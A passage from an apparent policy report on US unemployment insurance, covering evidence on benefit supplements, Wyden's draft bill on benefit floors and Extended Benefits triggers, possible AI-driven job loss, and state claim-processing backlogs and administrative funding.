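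### The supplements and job search

Higher benefits can slow the return to work because they reduce the financial gain from taking a job, and because they give people enough cash to turn down a poor offer and wait for a better one. Economists generally see the first effect as a drawback and the second as part of what insurance is for. In a 2008 study, Chetty compared people with and without savings or severance pay, and attributed about 60 per cent of the effect of benefits on time out of work to the extra cash.

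Before the pandemic, US studies typically found that raising benefits by 10 per cent lengthened unemployment by around 4 per cent, though estimates varied widely. Studies of the $600 supplement in 2020 found much smaller effects than those estimates implied. Altonji and colleagues at Yale examined timesheets from small businesses that spring and summer, and found that workers whose benefits had risen most relative to their pay returned to work about as quickly as others.

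Better evidence came from bank records. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2024), Ganong and colleagues followed JPMorgan Chase customers who received UI. A flat payment is a large raise for a low earner and a small one for a high earner, so they compared how quickly the two groups found jobs before and after each supplement started or stopped. People with the larger raises found jobs more slowly, but the difference was small. The implied reduction in total employment was less than 1 per cent.

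Petrosky-Nadeau and Valletta, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reached a similar answer about the $300 supplement using a different method. They estimated which job offers would be worth refusing, given how long the benefits would last. They calculated that in a given month in early 2021, seven of every 28 unemployed people would get an offer they would normally accept, and one of those seven would turn it down because of the extra $300.

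### States that stopped early

Governors joined the economists' debate in spring 2021. Montana announced on 4 May that it would leave the pandemic programmes, and many other Republican-led states followed after a weak national jobs report three days later. About half the states withdrew, so researchers could compare them with the rest.

Coombs and colleagues (2021) used bank records for more than 18,000 low-income workers who were unemployed and receiving benefits in late April. By early August, the withdrawal of pandemic benefits had cut the share still receiving benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share with a job by 4.4 points. So about one in eight of those who lost benefits found work as a result. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, and average earnings rose by $14 a week.

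Holzer, Hubbard and Strain found a larger effect in the government's monthly household survey. Among unemployed people aged 25 to 54, the rate of moving into work rose by about two-thirds in the states that withdrew. They estimated that if every state had withdrawn, national unemployment in July and August 2021 would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower, or roughly half a million fewer unemployed people.

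These results are hard to reconcile fully. The household survey represents the whole population but includes few unemployed people in any one state, so its monthly job-finding rates are erratic. The bank records follow the same people closely but cover only low-income users of a financial app. Both studies find that some people returned to work sooner, but benefits don't explain most of the remaining unemployment in either study.

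### Longer benefits after 2008

An older debate is about whether longer-lasting benefits slow the return to work. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended benefits to as many as 99 weeks in the worst-affected states. Comparing those states with the rest is misleading, because states got more weeks when their unemployment was already high.

Rothstein (2011) compared how quickly people with different amounts of remaining benefit left unemployment, and estimated that the extensions had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Part of that increase came from people who would otherwise have stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019) studied states that got extra weeks of benefits by mistake, because the number of weeks depended on early unemployment estimates that were later revised. They found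 that going from 26 weeks to 99 raised a state's unemployment rate by at most 0.3 points.

Hagedorn and colleagues (2013) instead concluded that the extensions accounted for most of the persistent rise in unemployment, based on a comparison of neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. They argued that longer benefits let workers hold out for higher wages, so employers created fewer jobs. This effect would not show up in a study of individual job search. But Boone and colleagues (2021) also compared border counties, using different employment data and methods, and found no significant effect on employment. The small estimates now look more convincing because several independent methods produced them, while others who repeated the border comparison did not find the large effect.

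### What recipients did with the money

The evidence on spending is less disputed. Researchers at the JPMorgan Chase Institute and two universities found that households receiving benefits in spring 2020 spent about 10 per cent more than before they lost work, while comparable households with jobs cut their spending by 10 per cent. Unemployed people still waiting for their first payment cut theirs by 20 per cent. In August, after the $600 supplement lapsed, recipients cut their spending by 14 per cent and used up about two-thirds of the savings they had built up since March.

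The early withdrawals in 2021 had the same effect on a smaller scale. Workers in the study by Coombs and colleagues cut spending by $145 a week, or about 52 cents for each dollar of lost benefits. These cuts also reduced sales at local businesses, including some that had complained they could not find staff.

How much benefits add to the wider economy is uncertain. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* says each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local activity, but cites no study. That is close to the estimate of about $1.90 by Di Maggio and Kermani, who compared how counties responded to local job losses before the pandemic. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimated only 67 cents per dollar for the enhanced benefits of 2020, partly because people could not go out and spend. The higher figure is probably a better guide for layoffs caused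 by AI, since shops and restaurants would be open.

### The bill's floors

Under Wyden's draft, benefits would replace 75 per cent of a worker's earnings, up to a maximum that states could set no lower than two-thirds of their average weekly wage. The 75 per cent would be based on earnings in the worker's best quarter of the base period. The Labor Department would determine each state's average weekly wage every October, and the new maximum would apply to claims from January.

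Setting maximums at two-thirds of a state's average weekly wage would help most where maximums are lowest. Mississippi's average weekly wage is roughly $950, so its maximum would rise from $235 to more than $600. Texas, which now sets its maximum at 47.6 per cent of its average wage, would go from $605 to about $847. Washington would have to raise its maximum by only about $71 and Oregon by $38. Linking maximums to wages would also end the long freezes in states such as Florida.

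The 2025 bill would raise payments further in two ways, according to the Office of Senator Bennet. It would add a federal allowance of $25 a week for each dependant, and a federally funded increase to 100 per cent of former pay during public health emergencies and other major disasters or emergencies. The October draft has a section on each, but its amounts could differ. If state computers could calculate it by then, the emergency increase would replace lost pay without giving some workers more than they used to earn, as the flat $600 did. A wave of AI layoffs would not obviously count as such an emergency.

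Consider a state whose average weekly wage is $1,400, slightly below Oregon's. Its maximum would have to be at least $933.

| Former weekly pay | 75 per cent of that pay | Minimum benefit under the draft | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $450 | $450 | 75% |
| $1,400 | $1,050 | $933 | 67% |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | $933 | 47% |

In a state that sets the lowest permitted maximum, the limit takes effect at eight-ninths of the average wage, or about $1,244 here. The worker on $600 therefore gets the full 75 per cent, while the worker on $2,000 and anyone on the average wage get a smaller share of their wages. Most workers probably earn less than $1,244, because very high salaries pull the average up.

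### Would a permanent increase keep people out of work?

The pandemic studies are weak support for a permanent increase in benefits, and this gives opponents of the bill their best argument. In 2020 employers had few vacancies, and many laid-off workers were waiting for their old jobs to reopen. Workers also knew that the supplement would soon end, so they had little reason to refuse a lasting job for a few months of extra money. These conditions would not apply to a higher benefit in an ordinary year.

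The older research is a better guide, and it is less reassuring. Raising a benefit from 50 to 75 per cent of pay increases it by half. If each 10 per cent increase adds around 4 per cent to time out of work, a 20-week spell of unemployment would last about 24 weeks. This estimate is rough because most of those studies examined smaller changes. The gain from working is also smaller than the difference between the gross wage and the benefit. Social Security and Medicare taxes reduce a $600 wage to about $554 but do not apply to benefits, so a $450 benefit replaces 81 per cent of the wage left after those taxes, before income tax. A parent would also save on childcare while out of work.

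Basing the benefit on the best quarter creates another problem for seasonal workers. Suppose a roofer earns $13,000 in the summer quarter and $6,500 in each of the others. The roofer's pay averages $625 a week over the year, but the draft's formula would give $750, or 120 per cent of that average. Congress could avoid this by capping the benefit at a share of average pay over the whole base period.

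If Chetty's result is right that most of the extra weeks of search come from people who would otherwise have to take the first job on offer, some of those weeks are worth paying for. It is less clear whether these people then find better jobs. An Austrian study by Nekoei and Weber found that nine more weeks of benefits raised wages in the next job by 0.5 per cent, while German research found that longer benefits slightly lowered them. The stronger argument for higher benefits is that the money covers rent and bills and supports local spending. Higher benefits also reduce employment less in a recession, because another claimant quickly fills a vacancy that one passes up.

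The draft would also strengthen the incentive to take part-time work. A claimant who takes a part-time job while looking for a full-time one can still receive part of the weekly benefit, but many states deduct most of the earnings from it. Mississippi, for instance, ignores only the first $40 a week. Under that rule, someone with a $450 benefit who earned $250 part-time would end up with $490, just $40 more than without the job. The draft would make states ignore earnings up to a third of the benefit, so the same person would end up with $600.

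A permanent 75 per cent replacement rate would probably lengthen unemployment somewhat among lower-paid workers when the economy is strong. The cost would fall mostly on the employers who pay for regular benefits, and supporters should not cite the 2020 studies as proof that it would be zero.

### Well-paid workers and the maximum

For the worker on $2,000 a week, the risk is instead that the benefit is too small. A benefit of $933 leaves a gap of more than $1,000 a week, so few people in that position would stay unemployed for the money, but they might fall behind on a mortgage based on their old salary.

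This matters for job losses from AI because many of the jobs AI could affect are well paid. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) rated occupations by how much of their work language models could speed up, and found that exposure tended to rise with pay. Exposed jobs will not necessarily disappear, and lower-paid clerical and customer service jobs are exposed too. But the median software developer earns about $2,560 a week, and $933 is 36 per cent of that. In Texas today, the same developer would get $605, or 24 per cent.

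Higher earners are more likely to have savings or severance pay, which is a reason to spend limited money on others first. A state could set a higher maximum, but its employers would have to pay for it. The federal dependants' allowance would barely help, since the developer would get another $50 a week with two children.

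## How long benefits last and what triggers more weeks

The hospital clerk who lost a job in mid-November 2026 would use up regular benefits in late May 2027 in a state that pays 26 weeks. In Florida, which now pays at most 12 weeks, benefits would end in mid-February. Extended Benefits (EB) would add weeks in either state only if unemployment rose sharply first. EB is currently off in every state, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, a regularly updated list from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favours stronger support for low-income households.

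### Regular benefits

Sixteen states now offer fewer than 26 weeks:

| Maximum weeks | States |
|---|---|
| 24 | Arizona, Montana |
| 21 | Idaho |
| 20 | Missouri, South Carolina |
| 16 | Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Oklahoma |
| 14 | Alabama, Georgia |
| 12 | Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Tennessee |

Massachusetts is the only state that offers more than 26 weeks. Its maximum is 30 weeks while the annual unemployment rate in any of its metropolitan areas is above 5.1 per cent. Virginia's maximum is unclear. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities shows it as 16 weeks in a table but leaves Virginia out of the list of states below 26, and the U.S. Department of Labor gave the state's maximum as 26 in January.

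The number of states with a maximum below 26 weeks of benefits has grown. Ulin, writing for OnLabor in 2021, counted ten before the pandemic, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counted 13 at one point after the pandemic programmes ended. Michigan, by contrast, raised its maximum from 20 weeks to 26 during the emergency, went back to 20, and restored the 26 weeks in 2025.

Eleven of the sixteen states adjust their maximum as unemployment changes. Louisiana, for example, pays 12 weeks while its average unemployment rate is below 5 per cent. These adjustments should lengthen benefits in a recession, but they can come late. Florida sets its maximum once a year, using the previous summer's unemployment rate, so people who lost jobs there in spring 2020 could get only 12 weeks. The maximum rose to 19 weeks in January 2021.

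Even where the maximum is 26 weeks, many claimants get fewer. Texas, for example, limits total benefits to 27 per cent of base-period wages. A Texan on modest, steady pay gets the full 26 weeks after working all four quarters of the base period, but about 13 after working two. Someone who barely meets the earnings test gets 10 weeks.

Wyden's October draft would require states to give every eligible claimant at least 26 weeks of benefits, whatever the unemployment rate and however short the claimant's work history. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, judged that the same requirement would have had the largest effect of any provision in an earlier bill.

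Under the requirement, some people who have worked very little would receive more in benefits than they had earned. Someone who just met the 2025 bill's earnings threshold, with $1,500 in a single quarter, would get $2,250 over 26 weeks. Illinois, which pays a uniform 26 weeks, prevents this by limiting total benefits to base-period wages, but the draft would override that limit. Congress could keep the limit with little loss to claimants, because the Jobseeker Allowance would bring most of these people up to $250 a week anyway.

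### Today's Extended Benefits triggers

Congress created the Extended Benefits (EB) program in 1970. It provides up to 13 or 20 extra weeks of benefits, depending partly on state law and economic conditions, according to *Unemployment Insurance*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

The triggers use two measures of unemployment. The total unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for work. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of workers in jobs that UI covers. Every state must use the first trigger in the table below, and the others are optional.

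| Measure | Level required | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, 13-week average | 5% | At least 20% above the average for the same weeks of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate, 13-week average | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, three-month average | 6.5% | At least 10% above the same months in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
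| Total rate, three-month average | 8% | At least 10% above the same months in either of the previous two years | Up to 20 |

The percentages in the third column are proportions of the earlier rate. For example, if the total rate was 6 per cent two years ago, it must now be at least 6.6 per cent. MichiganVotes' *2003 House Bill 4945 / Public Act 174* (2003), a record of the legislation that added a total-rate trigger in Michigan, gives the same comparisons.

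The compulsory trigger is very hard to reach. At the 2025 recipiency rate of 28 per cent, total unemployment would have to be roughly 18 per cent before the insured rate reached 5 per cent. Recipiency rises when layoffs do, so the actual figure would be lower, but a state could still go through a serious recession without reaching the trigger.

States have a financial reason not to adopt the easier triggers. The federal government normally pays half the cost of EB, and the state pays the rest from its trust fund. Congress covered the full cost for a time after the 2008 financial crisis, and many states then adopted the total-rate trigger temporarily. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2011) describes one such bill, which would have expired four weeks before the last week of full federal funding.

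States with fewer weeks of regular benefits also provide fewer weeks of Extended Benefits (EB). At the basic level, EB can last up to half as long as the state's regular maximum. At the higher level, which provides up to 20 weeks, the limit is 80 per cent of that maximum. When the basic level is in effect, a Floridian with 12 regular weeks gets six more, while someone in a state with 26 regular weeks gets 13.

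### Why a long slump can switch EB off

The comparison with earlier years is meant to stop EB from running permanently in states where unemployment is always high. But in a long slump, it can end EB while unemployment is still well above its earlier level. Suppose a state uses the total-rate trigger, and unemployment jumps from 5 to 9 per cent and stays there. In the first year, the rate is 80 per cent higher than a year before, and in the second it is 80 per cent higher than two years before, so EB stays on. In the third year, both comparison years are also at 9 per cent, so EB switches off even though jobs are no easier to find. To keep it on, unemployment would have to rise to 9.9 per cent.

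This became a problem after 2008. In August 2011, national unemployment was 9.1 per cent and 6.0 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to background material for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Congress had by then let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead of two, but this only postponed the problem. California lost Extended Benefits (EB) in May 2012, when its unemployment rate was still close to 11 per cent.

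The insured rate is also misleading in a long slump because it counts only people on regular benefits, so it falls when they run out of weeks as well as when they find work. In a state with a 12-week maximum, benefits run out within three months. The compulsory trigger is therefore hardest to reach in the states with the shortest benefits.

Once EB ends in a state, it cannot restart for at least 13 weeks, however quickly unemployment rises.

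### PEUC and its expiry dates

PEUC, the pandemic programme of extra weeks, did not use these tests. It added the same number of weeks in every state, whatever the local unemployment rate or regular maximum. But it had a fixed end date, which Congress had to extend twice.

| Law | Total weeks of PEUC | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, March 2020 | 13 | Late December 2020 |
| December 2020 law | 24 | Mid-March 2021, or early April for people already receiving it |
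| American Rescue Plan Act, March 2021 | 53 | 6 September 2021 |

Someone who first claimed at the end of March 2020 in a 26-week state moved to PEUC in late September and used up its original 13 weeks just after Christmas. The last week the programme covered ended on 26 December, and President Trump signed its extension the next evening. Most claimants remained eligible without a gap, but agencies needed federal instructions and new computer code before they could pay the extra weeks, and in some states people waited well into the new year. People who had used up their 13 weeks earlier in the autumn could not claim the extra weeks retroactively for the time they had already gone without benefits.

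The order of the programmes caused more confusion. Under the CARES Act, claimants drew PEUC before EB. The December law added 11 weeks of PEUC but required anyone already on EB to finish it before returning to PEUC. People who had used up both and moved to PUA now had to return to PEUC. Two people who lost the same job on the same day could be in different programmes, depending on how many weeks each had claimed and whether EB had ended in their state.

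Another problem arose when a claim was a year old, because the agency then had to check whether the person qualified for a new regular claim. A claimant on $400 a week who had done some part-time work during the year might qualify for only $120, and the original rules required them to take the lower benefit. The December law let states keep such people on PEUC if the new benefit would be at least $25 a week lower. The 2025 bill would permanently add a similar $25 rule to EB.

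The final expiry, in September 2021, had no transition period. By then the claimant from March 2020 could have drawn 75 of the 79 weeks they were entitled to, but could not collect the last four. More than 3 million people were still on PEUC, and most had no other programme to move to because EB was on in only a minority of states. National unemployment had been 5.2 per cent in August, well below its pandemic peak and below the 6.5 per cent at which the optional EB trigger begins.

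### The proposed triggers

Both versions of Wyden's bill would replace this system with one that the federal government funds in full and whose triggers apply in every state. The figures below come from the 2025 bill. The October draft has the same section headings on EB, but its figures could differ.

EB would switch on in a state when any of these conditions was met:

- the three-month average of total unemployment, in the state or nationally, is at least 5.5 per cent;
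- the national three-month average is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months;
- the state's insured rate is at least 5 per cent, with no comparison with earlier years.

The test of a 0.5-point national rise closely follows one that the economist Claudia Sahm devised to trigger automatic payments at the start of a recession. Higher unemployment would add more weeks:

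| Unemployment, in the state or nationally | Weeks of EB | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

The bill's 5.5 per cent trigger would immediately activate EB in two places that don't have it now, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. In the three months to April, unemployment averaged 5.7 per cent in the District and 6.1 per cent in Puerto Rico.

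NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* argues that the new triggers would also keep EB available for long enough, and the switch-off rules support this. After a national rise, EB would stay on until the average had fallen for at least two months in a row, was below 5.5 per cent and was less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger fired, so the extra weeks would no longer end just because a slump had levelled off. After EB switched off, people already receiving it could keep using their remaining weeks for up to six months. Under these rules, EB would have lasted until the autumn of 2021, and its recipients would not have lost all their benefits on a single day.

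Two smaller changes concern the rules that make EB harder to get than regular benefits. The Office of Senator Bennet says the bill would drop EB's separate work-history requirement and let states apply their own definition of an active job search. It would also end the mandatory 13-week wait before EB can restart in a state.

#### Is the maximum 52 weeks or 78?

CBS News reported that the October draft would "double" benefits to 52 weeks, and Blake gave the threshold as 8.5 per cent unemployment. Both numbers match the highest level in the 2025 bill, where 52 weeks of Extended Benefits follow 26 weeks of regular benefits. That bill would provide a total of 52 weeks at 6.5 per cent unemployment.

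Most likely, the news reports left out the regular weeks and the maximum is 78. The October draft keeps the 26-week minimum for regular benefits. If 52 were the total, the sponsors would have halved the extra weeks at the highest level, which would be odd given that the Senate Finance Committee describes the draft as an expansion of the earlier bill.

The 2025 maximum may be higher still. One clause in the U.S. Senate text adds 13 weeks, on top of the other increases, when the national-rise trigger and the 5.5 per cent trigger are both on. Read literally, it would allow 65 weeks of EB and 91 weeks in total. The summary from Senator Bennet's office does not mention the clause and gives a maximum of 52 weeks of EB, so the sponsors may not have intended that result.

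### A fast rise and a slow one

Suppose national unemployment has been steady at 4 per cent and then climbs by 0.4 points a month, reaching 6 per cent after five months. By the third month the three-month average is 4.8 per cent, 0.8 points above its low, so Extended Benefits (EB) switch on across the country as soon as the figures are out. By the fifth month the average is 5.6 per cent, which also meets the 5.5 per cent trigger. In a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits, people who lost jobs at the start of the rise would still have weeks left and would move to EB without a gap. Under today's rules the same recession would probably produce no EB in a state with average unemployment, because 6 per cent is below the optional trigger and the insured unemployment rate would be far below 5 per cent.

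Suppose unemployment starts at 4 per cent and rises by 0.04 points a month for three years, as companies replace departing staff with AI and occasionally close a department. It ends at 5.44 per cent, which means nearly 2.5 million more people out of work in a labour force of about 170 million. Yet neither national trigger is met, because the average is never more than 0.48 points above its lowest level of the past 12 months and never reaches 5.5 per cent.

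The 5.5 per cent trigger would fire in the 39th month if the rise continued. States that started with higher unemployment would reach it sooner, and one that began at 5 per cent and followed the same path would have EB after 14 months. Real figures are less smooth, and one bad quarter could push the national rise past 0.5 points. Even a slightly faster rise, of 0.042 points a month instead of 0.04, would fire the trigger after little more than a year.

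A local rise in unemployment, even a fast one, could also fail to trigger extra weeks, because the bill compares only the national rate with its recent low. Unemployment in South Dakota averaged 2.0 per cent in the three months to April. If several large call centres closed and the rate more than doubled to 5 per cent, workers there would get no extra weeks unless national unemployment also rose enough to trigger them.

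### Automatic triggers or a vote in Congress

When extra weeks of benefits depend on Congress, they have often come late. According to the Social Security Administration, Congress first added emergency weeks in November 1991, eight months after the 1990–91 recession ended, and had to add more the following February. In 2010 the emergency programme lapsed for about seven weeks while unemployment was "nearly 10%" (Senator Bennet's office, 2024). The Senate voted 59 to 39 to restore it that July, and SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reported that back payments could take several more weeks. Congress was late again in December 2020.

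Opponents of automatic triggers can point to March 2020, when Congress acted before any statistical trigger would have. The bill's national-rise trigger would not have fired until the April unemployment figures came out in May. Congress also saw that many of the people losing work were not covered by UI, so no trigger for extra weeks would have helped them. A vote also requires lawmakers to decide whether a particular downturn justifies the cost.

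False alarms are a more serious problem. In the summer of 2024 the national average rose just over 0.5 points above its low, which would have triggered EB in every state under the bill. Unemployment was only 4.3 per cent, and no recession followed that year. Only people who had used up their regular benefits could have received EB, which limits the cost, and the better studies find that longer benefits raise unemployment only slightly. Still, some of the money would have gone to places with plenty of job openings.

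The triggers would also take a choice away from states. Governors could leave PEUC early in 2021 because it was voluntary, but they could not leave EB, because employers in a state get their federal tax credit only if the state takes part. A governor who believed the extra weeks were keeping people out of work would be unable to end them, and Congress would have to pass a new law to do so.

Extra weeks still suit an automatic rule. Nobody needs them until regular benefits run out, so a delay of a month or two in the statistics does little harm, whereas a lapse in extra weeks hurts people whose regular benefits have just ended. Congress could still vote for more in an unusual crisis. It could also tie the end of an emergency programme to economic conditions instead of a date. Representatives Don Beyer and Derek Kilmer proposed this during a lapse in pandemic benefits, with a bill that would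 have continued the enhanced payments until conditions were closer to pre-crisis levels, according to the New Democrat Coalition's *Beyer, Kilmer Introduce Unemployment Legislation Amid Lapse In Benefits*.

The slow rise is harder to handle, but the bill could handle it better. If the national test looked back 24 months instead of 12, the rise of 0.04 points a month would trigger EB in its 14th month. A similar test for each state would cover the call centres in South Dakota. Both changes would cause more false alarms, which Congress could partly offset by starting with fewer than 13 extra weeks.

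The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to trade unions, takes this approach in *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks*. It would add weeks in small steps, going from the basic maximum of 30 weeks to 33 when unemployment reached either 5 per cent or 1.3 times its previous low. In the slow example, that would happen in the 25th month. The plan would also require the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs to rise before benefits were reduced again. That condition matters if AI shrinks whole occupations, because unemployment can fall just because people give up looking for work.

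## Processing claims: computers, staff and late payments

Federal and state laws determine who gets unemployment insurance (UI) benefits, how much and for how long, but how soon the money arrives depends on the state agency that processes the claim. Millions of workers faced delays during the pandemic. In June 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) added UI to its High-Risk List of government operations vulnerable to fraud, waste and mismanagement, and UI was still on the list in June 2026.

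### From application to appeal

A claim from the hospital clerk who lost a job in November 2026 would be easy to process. The clerk files online, and software checks the clerk's identity against government records and adds up the wages the hospital has already reported. The hospital confirms that it laid the clerk off for lack of work. The first payment could go out without anyone at the agency reading the claim.

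Suppose the hospital replies instead that it fired the clerk for repeated lateness. An adjudicator, the official who decides disputed claims, has to ask both sides what happened and let each respond to the other. The adjudicator decides whether the lateness counts as misconduct under state law and writes a decision that could survive an appeal. The case takes longer if the clerk misses a phone call or the hospital cannot find its warning letters.

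| Step | What software can do | What needs trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collect answers and catch missing ones | Help people who cannot file online or whose work history does not fit the form |
| Identity check | Compare details with government records | Examine documents when the records do not match |
| Wage check | Add up base-period wages and calculate the benefit | Trace wages that an employer reported wrongly or not at all |
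| Employer's reply | Send the notice and record an undisputed layoff | Question both sides when their accounts differ |
| Decision on a dispute | Gather the documents | Weigh the evidence and decide |
| Weekly certification | Check the answers and deduct part-time earnings | Look into a refused job or a week of illness |
| Payment | Send the money | Find out why a payment failed |
| Appeal | Schedule the hearing | Hold the hearing and rule on the case |

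Federal law requires states to hire adjudicators, the staff who decide who is eligible, through a merit system like other civil servants. A state can therefore pay a call-centre company to answer the phones, but not to decide disputed claims. New adjudicators also need months of training because they have to learn both the state's law and its computer system.

### How quickly states pay

The U.S. Department of Labor expects states to make at least 87 per cent of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first week that benefits cover, or within 21 days in states without an unpaid waiting week. Either way, the deadline falls four weeks after the start of the week in which the person applied. States should also decide 80 per cent of eligibility questions within 21 days of noticing them.

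The national average for on-time first payments was close to the 87 per cent standard before the pandemic. During the pandemic it was 66.4 per cent, according to a comparison reported by AllOnGeorgia, a local news site. A legislative analyst told a Delaware committee in January 2026 that it had recovered to about 83 per cent by 2025, according to Citizen Portal's automated summary of the hearing, *Delaware labor officials say backlog fell to about 1,999*. About one first payment in six was therefore still late in a year with few layoffs.

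Some states do much worse than the average. The figures below come from Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*, the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Division of Employment Security First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up* (2026), New York Focus' *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’* (2025) and CommonWealth Beacon's *Despite improvement, Mass. unemployment system remains one of the worst*.

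| State | Period | First payments made in time |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 2025 | 89% within 21 days |
| North Carolina | July 2024 to November 2025 | 72% within 14 days |
| New York | April to June 2025 | 55% to 58% within the federal limit |
| Massachusetts | December 2025 | Nearly 74% within 35 days |

Massachusetts did worse than its figure suggests, because the figure is based on a 35-day limit, which is much easier to meet. The federal standard for payment within 35 days is 93 per cent. Speed alone is a poor measure of how well an agency works. Michigan paid quickly, but about 21 per cent of its payments were incorrect.

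In North Carolina, 31,366 first payments, worth about $12.2 million in total, were late. They averaged roughly $390 each, often enough to cover a week's food and part of the rent for someone with no wages.

The timeliness rate can also hide a backlog, because it counts only claims that the agency has paid. An agency that paid simple claims promptly and left disputed ones undecided would score well. Its score would then fall when it cleared the backlog, even though its service was improving.

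States that miss the standard must send the Labor Department a corrective action plan. Amy Traub, a researcher at the National Employment Law Project, told New York Focus that the department rarely goes further. Its strongest penalty is to withhold administrative grants, which would leave a slow agency with even fewer staff.

### Spring 2020

New York's labour department usually received about 50,000 calls a week. In one week at the end of March 2020 it received around 8 million, many of them from people redialling after a busy signal. Claim websites crashed across the country, and Florida gave out paper forms because its site kept failing. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's mainframe still used.

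Old computers caused some of these failures, but Florida's site opened only in 2013 and cost nearly $80 million. State auditors had reported faults in it for years before the pandemic.

Agencies also had to program the $600 supplement and set up PUA almost immediately after the CARES Act became law on 27 March. The Labor Department issued its main instructions for PUA on 5 April, and many states did not start paying it until late April or May. Some states made freelancers apply for regular benefits and wait for a refusal before they could claim PUA, which gave overloaded agencies many extra claims that were certain to fail.

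Some claimants waited for months. In September 2020 California stopped taking new claims for two weeks while it worked on its backlog and added checks against fraud, according to *Funding the Administration of Unemployment Benefits* (Weidinger, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. California had hired thousands of people by then, but a team the governor sent to review the agency concluded that the hiring was slowing it down. The new staff could not decide complicated claims, and the experienced staff who could were busy training them.

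### How a four-week surge becomes a two-year backlog

Suppose an office can decide 10,000 claims a week and normally receives 8,000. Then 60,000 arrive every week for four weeks. The office receives 240,000 claims and decides 40,000, so 200,000 people are still waiting. Even if no one else applied, the office would need another 20 weeks to clear the backlog.

People keep losing jobs while the office works through its backlog. If new claims return to 8,000 a week and the office can decide 10,000, the backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a week and takes far longer to clear.

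| After the surge | Weeks needed to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| No new claims | 20 |
| 8,000 new claims a week | 100 |
| 8,000 new claims a week, with capacity doubled after eight weeks | About 23 |

Extra staff help considerably, but only once they can decide claims. The surge in this example is mild compared with the one in late March 2020, when national initial claims were about 31 times their level three weeks earlier.

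Automation helps most with simple layoffs, which make up much of any surge. If software could decide 70 per cent of the claims in the example, staff would have to handle only 18,000 a week. The backlog after four weeks would be 32,000, and the same office could clear it in just over four weeks.

But the office would probably not keep the same staff. In a normal week, only 2,400 claims would need a person, and an agency under pressure to save money might keep only enough adjudicators for 3,000. The surge would then leave a backlog of 60,000, and at 600 spare decisions a week, clearing it would again take 100 weeks. Far fewer people would be waiting, but anyone with a disputed claim would wait as long as before. To shorten those waits, a state has to both automate and keep more staff than it needs in a quiet year.

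### Why agencies enter a recession short of staff

The way federal funding is set makes it hard to keep those extra staff. The federal government pays most of state agencies' running costs, and its basic grants came to $3.4 billion in fiscal year 2025. *Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study* (Needels, Hock and colleagues, 2026), research for the Labor Department, describes the process. Each year officials forecast how many claims states will receive, and Congress approves a sum based on the forecast. The department then divides the money largely according to each state's past costs and workload.

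When unemployment is low, the grants shrink and agencies leave posts empty. A state that spends less one year may then get less the next, because its recorded costs have fallen. States report their costs on a form that has no place for the staff they could not afford to hire. They also generally have only three months after the financial year ends to commit what is left of a grant, or up to two years longer for automation, so they cannot build up a reserve for the next recession.

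The grants roughly cover costs over the long run, but their timing is a problem. Needels and colleagues found that from 2002 to 2023 federal money, including one-off grants, was only 0.5 per cent less than states spent. In the five years before the 2020 recession, however, states spent $926 million more than they received, about 27 per cent of a typical year's costs. In fiscal year 2020 federal funding more than doubled, while costs rose by only 24 per cent. Part of the difference was grant money that states could spend later. The rest fits what administrators told the researchers, that an agency used to running with few staff cannot easily absorb a sudden surge of work and money.

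The automatic top-up is also small. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provides an extra $28.6 million for every 100,000 claims by which the weekly average exceeds 3.075 million. If the average reached 4.075 million, a third above the threshold, states would share $286 million, or about 8 per cent of the basic grants for 2025. They would receive the money after the claims had come in.

Weidinger argues that people who complain about underfunding overlook a lot of emergency money. In 2020 Congress promised to pay the full cost of administering the temporary programmes, but the Labor Department has never published how much it paid. Even 1 per cent of the benefits would be more than $7 billion. This is a fair objection to claims that states got too little overall. But Weidinger also accepts that funding tends to be lowest during expansions, when agencies should be preparing for the next recession,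 and emergency money arrives too late to pay for that preparation.

He proposes letting states set and collect the administrative tax themselves. A state that wanted a better agency could then pay for one without waiting for Congress. But legislatures under pressure from employers might choose a low tax, and small states might struggle because a computer system costs nearly as much for few claims as for many. A federal minimum grant that did not fall with unemployment would deal with the timing more directly, though Congress would have to pay for some staff who were not busy.

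It is unclear how much better agencies would perform with more money. Needels and colleagues found that states with more federal funding relative to their costs performed better on average, but only when the comparison included one-off grants. They found no such link for annual grants alone or for the states' own money. The link they did find is a correlation, and it may exist because well-run states are better at winning grants.

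### What states have repaired

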